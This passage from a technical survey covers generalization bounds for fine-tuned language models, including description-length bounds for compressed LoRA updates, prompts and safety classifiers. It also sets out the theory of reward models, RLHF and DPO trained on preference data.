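This bound was non-vacuous, rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels, and ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty. It also fell with n at about the same rate as the test error. A standard PAC-Bayes measure over weights gave nearly the same values for all three datasets. Of the three approaches, a well-chosen prior has the strongest support from the later evidence, because only it did well on all three demands in the same experiments.

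However, these experiments used image datasets with two classes. The researchers approximated p with a Gaussian process, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network with random weights. The measure is therefore stable partly because it ignores the optimizer and the features the network learns. It also cannot account for a pretrained starting point. The guarantee applies to a random draw from Q rather than to the trained network.

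Zhang and Louis are more critical of priors that favour compressible networks, even though these priors have produced the tightest bounds. When they examined such bounds for image classifiers, the compressed network's high training error accounted for most of the bound. The complexity term was almost the same for every n, which they see as a failure to reflect the difficulty of learning. A nearly constant complexity term is an advantage for a guarantee, however, because it is divided by n and so adds less to the bound as n grows, as it should.

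Cheng and colleagues found further evidence for measuring the function a network computes rather than its weights. They took pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network still had the larger generalization gap. Across four architectures pooled together, this happened in 29.9% of pairs when they measured complexity by the size of the weights, and in 2.1% when they used the size of the network's output scores. Sharpness worked best when they measured it over large changes to the weights.

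The method makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex. It also failed for one type of network, a WideResNet without batch normalization, with an error rate of 31% even when using output scores. The result is about the gap in loss and may not apply to classification error rates, because larger scores can increase the cross-entropy loss from each mistake without increasing the number of mistakes.

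### Tests on fine-tuned models

In *Generalization Measures for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Bassi, Ataman and Cho (2024) fine-tuned mBERT, a multilingual language model, to judge whether one English sentence follows from another, then tested it in 14 other languages. They compared four training methods, with eight runs of each, and found no strong relationship between accuracy and the Frobenius distance from the pretrained weights, although the method that moved the weights far also performed worst overall.

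The test measured accuracy in languages missing from the fine-tuning data, so it assessed performance under distribution shift rather than the generalization gap. The English training set was also hundreds of times larger than 1,000 examples. Bassi and colleagues found that accuracy was higher where sharpness was lower, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.85 on this task. But their scatter plots for individual models compare one model's results across languages, so they don't show which of two models generalizes better.

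Other studies of fine-tuning look at sharpness instead of distance, and their findings differ. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its measure tracked the generalization gap in 72 versions of CLIP, a model of images and text, fine-tuned on ImageNet with different hyperparameters. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also studied CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and found that flatter ones consistently did worse under distribution shift. Both results can be true because the papers use different measures of sharpness and different test data.

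According to *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024), flatter solutions generalized better among runs from the same pretrained checkpoint, but this correlation disappeared or even reversed when the researchers combined runs from checkpoints pretrained at different learning rates. So even if a measure predicts generalization among fine-tuned versions of each base model, a developer can't rely on it to compare fine-tuned versions of different base models.

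*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with three optimizers. Sharper solutions tended to have smaller gaps in loss with AdamW, which is the closest of the three to the optimizers developers use for fine-tuning. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) says that the link between sharpness and generalization "has barely been discussed" for LoRA.

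None of these studies tested whether distance from the pretrained weights predicts the generalization gap when a language model with billions of weights is fine-tuned on about 1,000 preference or safety examples. They also didn't test whether that distance, divided by √n, shrinks along with the gap as the dataset grows from a few hundred to a few thousand examples.

Testing whether a measure ranks fine-tuned models correctly would need far more held-out data than training data. Suppose two models have true errors of 5% and 7%. With a separate test set of 500 requests for each, the measured difference has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the worse model could come out ahead by chance. With 10,000 requests each, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, which is small enough to check the ranking.

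## Language models: bounds from compressed updates and prompts

Some of the tightest bounds for language models use description length instead of norms or distances, so a developer can improve the bound by finding an update that takes fewer bits to encode.

### Counting bits instead of measuring distance

The union bound for a finite class divides the failure probability δ equally among the models, but an unequal division also works. Suppose a developer chooses a code before seeing the training data. The code gives each possible update to the pretrained model its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. Let C(h) be the length of the string for model h. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^(−C(h)) add up to at most 1 over all the models, so the developer can allow model h a failure probability of δ · 2^(−C(h)) without exceeding δ in total.

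Set exp(−2nt²), Hoeffding's limit on the chance of a gap of t or more, equal to the share for h and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This description-length bound is a PAC-Bayes bound in which the prior gives model h probability 2^(−C(h)) and the posterior puts all its probability on a single model.

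The bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the update, not on how far the update moves the weights from initialization. Multiplying every weight by 1.5 moves the model a long way but takes only a few bits to describe if the code has a command for it. Describing unrelated tiny changes to each of four billion weights takes billions of bits, even though those changes hardly move the model.

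The bound also has no conditions on width, depth or the training method, though the loss must lie between 0 and 1. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which applies the same theorem to AI agents that do machine learning research, states the main condition: the set of descriptions and the decoder that turns a description into a model must not depend on the data. In fine-tuning, the decoder includes the pretrained model, which must therefore be independent of the fine-tuning examples, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds for fine-tuning.

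A compressed file doesn't usually mark its own end, so a valid code must also record the file's length. For a file of C bits, one common method adds 2 ln C to the term C ln 2. This is negligible for a file of several thousand bits, but for a 15-bit file it increases the total by about half.

### From image classifiers to pretraining

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues made this bound practical for large networks. In 2022, they trained image classifiers in a small random subspace of the weights, rounded the result to a few levels and measured the length of the compressed file. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to pretraining with a method called SubLoRA. A fixed random matrix expands a short vector into a full LoRA update, and training adjusts only the vector. An arithmetic code then stores the rounded vector, using fewer bits for levels that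 occur often. Choosing a setting such as the LoRA rank from N options adds log₂ N bits to the total.

Lotfi and colleagues cap the cross-entropy by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. No token's probability can then fall below α divided by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss is at most about 18.9 bits per token.

A sequel in 2024 treated individual tokens instead of sequences as data points. *Requential Coding* (2026) shortened the descriptions with a code based on self-generated training data. With two billion tokens of web text, its bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per token as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Bounds based on rounding an ordinary trained model got worse as the models grew.

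These results depend on very large datasets. The bound divides the description length by the number of tokens, so a million-bit description adds little when there are billions of tokens. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples requires a far shorter description.

### Counting LoRA's trained numbers

The simplest description of a LoRA update lists every trained number. If there are p numbers with q bits each, C is pq. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) reaches almost the same bound through a 2017 theorem by Xu and Raginsky. For a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem limits the average gap to √(I/2n), where I is the mutual information between the update and the training set. An update of pq bits can't carry more than pq ln 2 nats of information, so

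average gap ≤ √( pq ln 2 / 2n )

*Beyond LoRA* (2026) uses the same estimate to compare variants of LoRA. The bound holds only on average over possible training sets, so it has no δ.

For a rank-8 update to one 2,560-by-2,560 matrix, this bound gives 1,500 percentage points, the same as the finite-class bound. Training only one of LoRA's two factors halves p and reduces the bound to about 1,070 points. For the bound to limit the average gap to 10 points with 1,000 examples, pq can be at most 28 bits, too few to store two 16-bit numbers.

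### A four-billion-parameter model with a one-kilobyte update

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for reinforcement learning on a language model with billions of weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running unit tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the model's accuracy.

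The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the final model, so the method can use a larger model during training. It first trains a teacher with ordinary rank-64 LoRA, which is far too large for a useful bound. A much smaller student then learns from the teacher. The student generates an answer, and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for every token, instead of one reward for the whole answer.

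The student uses TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix along its leading singular directions. Sixteen fixed random matrices determine how these directions can combine, and training adjusts only their coefficients. Each of the 249 weight matrices has 16 coefficients, for a total of 3,984 trained numbers. The singular directions can be computed from the pretrained weights and the random matrices from a fixed seed, so neither adds to the description length.

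Finally, Zhu and colleagues round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values. In the mathematics experiment, recording which value each number takes requires 7,642 bits, or 1.9 bits per number. Storing the five values takes another 80 bits, and recording how many values are used, out of ten options, takes 4 bits. The total is 7,726 bits, just under a kilobyte. On average over the four tasks, the teacher's update takes 14,796 times as many bits as the student's.

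### Sampled text as a fixed function of noise

A language model normally samples each token at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The distribution of the generated text also differs between models, which complicates a bound that must hold for all models at once.

Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. For every token in the vocabulary, they draw a random number from the Gumbel distribution and add it to the logarithm of the token's probability. The token with the largest sum becomes the next token. Because the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability that the model gave it.

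Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2. Their logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61. Adding noise values of 0.1 and 1.2 gives −0.12 and −0.41, so the model writes "yes". If the second noise value is 2.0, the sum for "no" is 0.39 and the model writes "no".

The problem, the noise and the update determine the whole answer. The noise doesn't depend on the update, so Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound apply as before.

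### The mathematics bound

Let n be the number of training problems and s the number of sampled answers per problem. Running the model on every problem would be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy on a random subsample of n₀ problems. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√s) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2n ) − √( ln(3/δ) / 2n₀ )

For mathematics, C ln 2 is 5,355, and the other two terms in the numerator under the first square root add 22. With 456,285 problems, that square root is 0.077. With 64 answers per problem, the factor in front is 1.125, so the main penalty is 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points. The subsample of 4,096 problems adds 2.2 points. The same calculation for the other tasks gives these penalties.

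| Task | Training problems | Description length (bits) | Main penalty (points) | With subsampling (points) | Main penalty with 1,000 problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 184 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 123 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.4 | 128 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 188 |

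The guaranteed accuracies were 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracies and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The programming and general-knowledge updates were shorter because more than 80% of their numbers rounded to the same value near zero. On database queries, the base model was right about 5% of the time. An answer counted only if it appeared in the required format, so part of the large improvement may come from learning that format.

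Training TinyLoRA directly with reinforcement learning, without the teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by an average of 15 points. Ordinary LoRA on the four-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds even at rank 1, whatever the number of levels.

The penalty could be slightly smaller. The average reward over 64 answers to a problem is between 0 and 1, and these averages are independent across problems, so a single use of Hoeffding's inequality covers both sources of randomness. This removes the factor of 1.125 and reduces 8.6 points to 7.7. However, the subsampling term assumes that the model was chosen without looking at the subsample. If the researchers compared all ten numbers of levels on the same 4,096 problems, that term should be 2.8 points instead of 2.2.

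A more serious concern is that the base model may not be independent of the problems. The mathematics problems come from a public collection, NuminaMath, and the general-knowledge set includes older public tests such as MMLU and ARC. If Qwen3.5-4B was pretrained on these problems, the proof does not apply. Zhu and colleagues do not list this among their limitations.

Each of their training runs also used at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics problems (200 steps with 64 problems per step). If the bound used only 12,800 problems, the main penalty would be about 52 points. Most of the other problems could have served as a held-out test of the teacher itself, and 4,096 of them would have given a margin of 1.9 points.

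### How many bits 1,000 examples can pay for

With 1,000 problems, all four updates in the table give vacuous bounds. If the penalty is set to 0.1 and the sampling terms are left out, the numerator can be at most 2 × 1,000 × 0.1² = 20. The confidence term ln(3/δ) is 4.1 at 95% confidence. A 15-bit description adds 10.4 for its contents and 5.4 for its length, for a total of 19.9. The longest description allowed is therefore about 15 bits, which is enough to choose among 32,768 updates but not to store one 16-bit weight.

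If all descriptions have the same length, the code doesn't need to record the length. The limit is then 24 bits with the basic bound's confidence term of ln(1/δ).

The budget is larger when the model makes few mistakes on its training examples. With no mistakes, the bound becomes (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/n. A bound of 10% on the true error then allows an update of up to 125 bits. A useful update therefore has to be extremely short, or the pretrained model must already be close to solving the task.

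### Adapting a safety judge with 80 bits

Lamb and colleagues studied pretrained models whose original task was already close to the target task. They adapted five guardrail models, which classify requests or responses as safe or unsafe, to the labelling rules of four datasets. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The two smallest datasets contained 792 responses to jailbreak attempts and 1,344 user prompts.

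Their method, LoRA-GT, is a version of TinyLoRA in which all the matrices in a layer share the same coefficients. In the smallest version for a 32-layer model, each layer has one trained number, rounded to 2 bits. The layers share one 16-bit scale that converts the rounded values back to ordinary numbers, so the full description takes 32 × 2 + 16 = 80 bits. Giving each layer its own scale would take 576 bits, 512 of them for the scales.

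LoRA-GT gave non-vacuous bounds even on the two small datasets, and its bound was the tightest in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. Ordinary LoRA's bounds were vacuous in every combination. They were vacuous even with 300,567 training examples, because the LoRA descriptions for that dataset took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

The shorter description reduced accuracy somewhat. On the largest dataset, LoRA-GT's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than ordinary LoRA's, but its bound on the error was between 16.9% and 22.6% instead of 100%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from training so few numbers, not from rounding them. Rounding to 2 bits gave the best average bounds on the two small datasets, while 4 bits worked better on the two large ones. With more data, each extra bit raises the bound less, and the mistakes caused by rounding matter more.

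The original judge is hard to beat under the bound because it takes no bits to describe. Suppose it makes mistakes on 10% of 1,000 examples. With 95% confidence, the Chernoff form of the bound limits its true error to 12.5%. A judge with an 80-bit update needs a training error of about 2.5% to get the same limit. A smaller improvement may still be real, but we can't confirm it with this bound.

### Prompts as short descriptions

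A developer can also keep the weights fixed and search for a better prompt. Each candidate is then a piece of text, and the prior can be a language model. A prompt's description length is −log₂ of the probability that the language model assigns to it, so natural sentences have shorter descriptions than strange ones.

A code that treats all tokens equally uses 15.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of 50,000, or 78 bits for a five-token prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that a guarantee for every transformer and every data distribution needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the prompt's length. A language model prior can do better on a particular task if it assigns high probability to the prompts that work.

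Victor Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They chose prompts for the image-and-text model CLIP using datasets of around 10,000 images or more, and often obtained bounds within a few points of the test error. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* tested the approach with only 150 to 300 examples, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. An automatic search proposed edits to the prompt for 200 steps to try to minimize the bound, which held with 90% confidence.

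The researchers made relevant prompts more likely under the prior by conditioning it on an introduction that described the following text as a prompt for detecting hate speech. A prompt's description length in nats is the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the prior.

| How the prompt was chosen | Introduction for the prior | Cost (nats) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
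| By hand | none | 39.6 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 198% |
| By hand | written by hand | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 150% |
| Search for accuracy | written by hand | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% |
| Search for a low bound | none | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88% |
| Search for a low bound | written by hand | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Search for a low bound | learned from earlier prompts | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

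Minimizing the bound selected the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which takes 17.4 nats (25 bits) to encode. Searching for accuracy produced a much longer prompt with a lower training error but a higher test error, as expected from overfitting. However, the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that minimizing the bound improves accuracy.

In the last row, the prior's introduction came from an earlier search on the same task, so the guarantee holds only if that search used different examples.

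A bound of 46.8% is barely below the 50% error rate of coin-flipping, partly because the researchers used a loose formula. Their reported values match that formula for about 250 examples. The Chernoff form, which follows the binomial distribution more closely when errors are rare, would give a bound of about 30% for the same prompt and training error.

### Training through a few hundred comparisons

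An update can change many weights and still have a short description if training uses very little information from the data. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, achieve this with a method named BBoxER. At each step, an optimizer proposes a random change to the model. The researchers compare the changed model's accuracy on the whole training set with that of the best model so far. The optimizer receives only the one-bit result of this comparison.

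With a fixed random seed, b comparisons can lead to at most 2^b different models. The union bound then limits the gap in either direction to t with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

b ≤ (2nt² + ln δ)/ln 2 − 1

The number of weights that the optimizer changes doesn't appear. In the experiments it ranged from about 4,000 to 266,000.

The main training set was GSM8K, which has 7,473 school math problems. The researchers set the limit at 100 to 150 steps, which corresponds to a generalization gap of 7 to 8.5 points with 95% confidence. With 1,000 problems and a gap of 10 points, the formula allows only 23 steps.

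Accuracy improved only slightly within this budget. When BBoxER adjusted the normalization layers for 150 steps, average test accuracy over five runs rose from 55.0% to 55.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.3% to 77.8% for its instruction-tuned version. Qwen-2.5-3B improved more, from 80.0% to 82.9%.

On the instruction-following Llama model, five passes of ordinary fine-tuning improved test accuracy by 7.9% relative to the original. BBoxER improved it by 0.15% after 150 steps, 2.0% after 300 and 3.9% after 1,200. The guarantee for 1,200 steps allows a generalization gap of about 24 points.

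Parallel runs use the bits more efficiently. Three separate runs of 100 steps can produce at most 3 × 2¹⁰⁰ final models, so specifying the best one takes about 102 bits instead of 300. In a single experiment of this kind, test accuracy rose by 7.1 points. The bound permits a gap of about 7 points, so this result is hardly enough to guarantee an improvement over the original model. Each step also requires a full pass over the training set.

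The table below gives the Chernoff form of the description-length bound for each of these methods, assuming 1,000 examples, 10% training error and 95% confidence.

| Update | Description length (bits) | Limit on the true error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.5% |
| The hate-speech prompt | 25 | 17% |
| LoRA-GT, smallest version | 80, plus 11 for the length | 24% |
| BBoxER, 150 steps | 150 | 29% |
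| TinyLoRA student for programming | 3,426, plus its length | 95% |
| TinyLoRA student for mathematics | 7,726, plus its length | 99.8% |

In practice, the training errors would differ, because an update with more bits can usually fit the examples better. But between 25 and 150 bits, each additional bit adds about a tenth of a point to the limit.

### Guarantees for the uncompressed model

A bound that relies on compression covers only the compressed model. In Zhu and colleagues' work, the compressed models are student models, which kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the student or find a way to extend the guarantee to the teacher.

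Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, extend it by measuring how often the two models disagree. Call the model that the developer wants to use the target, and the compressed model the surrogate. Whenever the target is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two models give different answers. Therefore

true error of target ≤ true error of surrogate + probability that they disagree

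The description-length bound limits the first term. Estimating the second term requires new examples but no labels, because the developer only has to compare the two models' answers. The target model can have any architecture and training method.

On CIFAR-10, a compressed ResNet-18 served as the surrogate for an ordinary ResNet-18, the target. The surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and a bound of 20.2%. The target had a lower test error of 5.8% but a higher bound of 35.1%. A norm-based bound for the same target was about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

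They also tested two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates trained on about 500,000 labelled reviews and on the target's answers to unlabelled ones. The Huber loss could be at most 0.18 here. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, compared with a measured loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, compared with 0.010. The surrogates' updates took about two kilobytes. With 1,000 labelled examples, updates of that size would add more than 200 points to the description-length bound.

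An 80-bit surrogate would be short enough. Suppose its limit is 24%, as in the table, and it disagrees with the fully fine-tuned model on 8% of 10,000 unlabelled requests. The probability of disagreement is then at most about 8.5%, and the limit for the full model is about 33%. Each of the two limits can fail with probability 5%, so the combined guarantee has 90% confidence.

The upper bound on the target's error is always higher than the bound on the surrogate's, even if the target is far more accurate. If the surrogate errs on 15% of requests and the target on none, they disagree on those 15%, so the target's bound is at least 30%. This method can show that a large model isn't much worse than its compressed version, but not that it is better.

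It is more useful for checking small changes to a model. Bazinet and colleagues compared DistilBERT and GPT-2 with versions whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits. In the best cases, they could guarantee that the true errors of the original and rounded models differed by at most about 2 points. This calculation doesn't require a separate bound for either model.

The method also works better for classification than for text generation. Two models rarely write exactly the same answer, so they would disagree almost always, even when both answers were acceptable. Comparing whether the answers are correct would avoid this problem but requires new labelled examples, which a developer could use to test the target directly. The researchers leave text generation to future work.

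*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) also uses a simpler stand-in for an unmodified language model. It replaces one layer's activations with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few features from a large dictionary. The bound depends on the number of features that appear across the data and includes the change in loss caused by the replacement. It became non-vacuous for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B with about 50,000 evaluation samples. The language model and autoencoder are both fixed before this evaluation, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the original model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound, but defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalizes.

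## Preference data: reward models, RLHF and DPO

Developers use preference data to train models for qualities such as kindness and safety, which a program can't check the way it can check the answer to a mathematics problem. In this data, a person or another model has picked the better of two responses to a prompt. Training on these comparisons violates several conditions of the earlier bounds, including the requirement that the loss be bounded.

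### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change it.

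A reward model's margin z on a pair is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. Training minimizes cross-entropy, which for a pair is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 3.05 at a margin of −3.

### RLHF and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref for the reference policy it started from. Training maximizes

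average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where KL is now the divergence between the two models' responses, averaged over prompts. The penalty discourages the language model from drifting towards strange text that happens to score well. If the language model could represent any distribution, the best one would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy refuses a harmful request 20% of the time and answers it 80% of the time. Let refusing have a reward of 1 and answering a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the best policy refuses 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, it refuses 99.98% of the time.

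Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin:

z = β [ ln(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ]

where y₁ is the preferred response. DPO puts this margin into the logistic loss and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Every margin starts at zero, because the model and the reference policy are identical before training.

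### Distance between weights and divergence between outputs

RLHF's KL penalty and the earlier distance bounds both grow as a model moves away from its starting point, but the penalty measures the change in the model's output distribution, while the bounds measure the change in its weights. PAC-Bayes bounds also use a KL divergence, but between two distributions over weights.

A model's weights can move far with little change in its probabilities, or move slightly and change them a lot. A language model's output layer has one row of weights for each token. If there are 50,000 tokens, adding the same vector of length 1 to every row moves the weights a distance of 224 but leaves every probability unchanged, because all the tokens' scores change by the same amount. The final hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have an average length of about 140 on one collection of statements. Moving a single row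 by 0.05 in the direction of such a state raises that token's score by about 7 and multiplies its odds by about 1,000.

A developer therefore can't use a small KL divergence as the distance in a norm-based bound. The divergence is also an average over prompts, so a value of 0.1 nats could mean that the model moved by 10 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the others.

### A loss with no upper limit and no minimum

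The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the margin z is −1/(1 + e^z), which lies between −1 and 0, so the loss is Lipschitz in the margin. But like cross-entropy in general, it has no upper bound, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply unless the scores are bounded.

When the pairs are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gives every training pair a positive margin, no finite weights minimize the loss, and training can keep increasing them. A one-dimensional example shows how fast they grow. Let the margin equal a single weight that starts at zero, and let training follow the slope continuously:

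dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z and integrating gives z + e^z = t + 1. For large t, e^z is far larger than z, so z is close to ln t.

| Training time t | Margin, and distance from the start | Main term of the linear bound, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 44 points |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 87 points |

The last column uses the linear bound from the section on two-layer networks, 2rB/√n, with inputs of length 1 and a ramp-loss threshold of 1. The model ranks every pair correctly throughout, but the bound keeps growing. In this example, raising the threshold along with the margin would cancel the growth, because scaling up a linear model doesn't change its decisions. This simple fix doesn't work for a deep network, because its scores don't scale in proportion to its weights. Its distance from the pretrained weights depends on when the developer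 stops training.

Variants of DPO replace the logistic loss with another, such as the squared loss in IPO or the hinge loss in SLiC. Im and Li (2025) study a family that includes both in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*

| Loss | Upper limit | Lipschitz in the margin | Margin at which it stops falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: ln(1 + e^(−z)) | none | yes | never |
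| IPO: (z − ½)² | none | no | ½ |
| SLiC: max(0, 1 − z) | none | yes | 1 |
| Ramp loss with threshold 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

### Clipping, early stopping and penalties

Clipping the loss at a fixed value makes it bounded. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a clipped loss, the ramp loss, to obtain the linear bound again for a reward that is linear in fixed features. The inputs are the differences between the two responses' features. For 1,000 pairs, weights and inputs of length at most 1, and a threshold of 1, the main term is again 6.3 percentage points, and the confidence term is 8.6 points at 95% confidence. The developer can still train with the logistic loss, because a suitably shifted logistic loss is never smaller than the ramp loss. However, clipping the loss in the bound does not stop the weights from growing during training, so the main term can still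 become large.

Early stopping limits that growth, as does a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. In the one-dimensional example, adding 0.005z² to the loss moves the minimum from infinity to about 3.4. Projecting the weights onto a ball has a similar effect. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) restricts the weights this way to prove that gradient descent on the reward-learning loss converges quickly. The restriction matters because the logistic loss becomes almost flat at large margins.

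RLHF's KL penalty addresses a different problem, the shift from the reference policy's responses to the new policy's. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for π* implies that no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. That factor is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. So, at least when β is large, a reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses can't be wrong too often on the new policy's.

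In DPO, β does not limit the weights in this way. On separable pairs, the loss keeps falling for every positive β as the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero. A smaller β only means the probabilities must change more to reach a given margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

### Learning a reward from fixed features

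In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show how accurately comparisons reveal the rewards, rather than bounding the error on pairs. They consider rewards of the form θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features, such as the last hidden state of a frozen language model, and θ is the weight vector of a new output layer. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for some true vector θ*.

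Let a be the limit on the length of θ times the limit on the length of φ, so that every reward lies between −a and a. When the pairs cover all d directions, the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences on the training pairs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(2 + e^a + e^(−a)) · √((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

The first factor comes from the curvature of the logistic loss. If one response is far better than the other, raters almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. The factor is 5.1 for a = 1 and 150 for a = 5, so the larger rewards require almost 900 times as many pairs.

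With 1,000 pairs, 4,096 features, a = 1 and 95% confidence, the expression is about 10. True and predicted differences both lie between −2 and 2, so the error can't exceed 4. If the unspecified constant were 1, reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 10.6 million pairs. The full-coverage assumption also fails here, because 1,000 pairs span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 directions. The general version of the theorem handles this by adding a regularization term.

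A small error on the training pairs does not guarantee good responses, because the new policy may favour responses that differ from the reference in directions the pairs rarely cover. Suppose one direction is whether a refusal offers an alternative, and the two responses in a pair differ in that direction in only 1% of pairs, by 1 each time. An error of 0.5 in that direction's weight adds only 0.05 to the root-mean-square error on the training pairs, but changes the reward of a response that offers an alternative by 0.5.

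The coverage condition limits this kind of magnification. Let Σ be the average of the matrices (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the training pairs, where φ₁ and φ₀ are the features of the two responses. The condition requires

‖Σ^(−1/2) (average features of the best responses − v)‖

to be reasonably small, where v is any fixed reference vector. In the example, the uncommon direction contributes 1/√0.01, or 10, to this number if the best responses differ from v by 1 in that direction.

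Even when the condition holds, picking the response with the highest estimated reward can fail. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with four possible responses in which this method loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, for every n above 1. A rarely compared response can get a high estimate by chance, and the policy then always chooses it. They fix this by subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate before choosing. The loss of this pessimistic policy is at most the coverage number times the error bound. They argue that RLHF's penalty has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

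The theorem limits only the length of θ and does not involve the distance from the pretrained weights. For a new output layer that starts at zero, this length is the layer's distance from its starting point. Developers usually train the layers below as well, which changes the features, so the theorem no longer applies.

### When the rewards are known

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study what happens after reward learning. They assume that the true reward of every response is known and equals θ*·φ(x, y), with fixed features. The n training examples are prompts without comparisons. The policy is

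π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y))

so θ = 0 gives the reference policy. The length of θ is therefore a distance from the start, though only in the weights of this linear layer. The proofs limit θ to a ball whose radius R is three times the limit on the length of θ*. A weaker KL penalty makes θ* longer and the ball larger, because the researchers divide all rewards by the penalty's strength.

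Let V(θ) be the covariance matrix of the features when responses are sampled from π_θ, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient of the training objective is V(θ)(θ* − θ), where θ* is the vector of true weights. If V(θ) is invertible, the gradient is zero only at θ*, so training on a finite set of prompts could recover θ* exactly.

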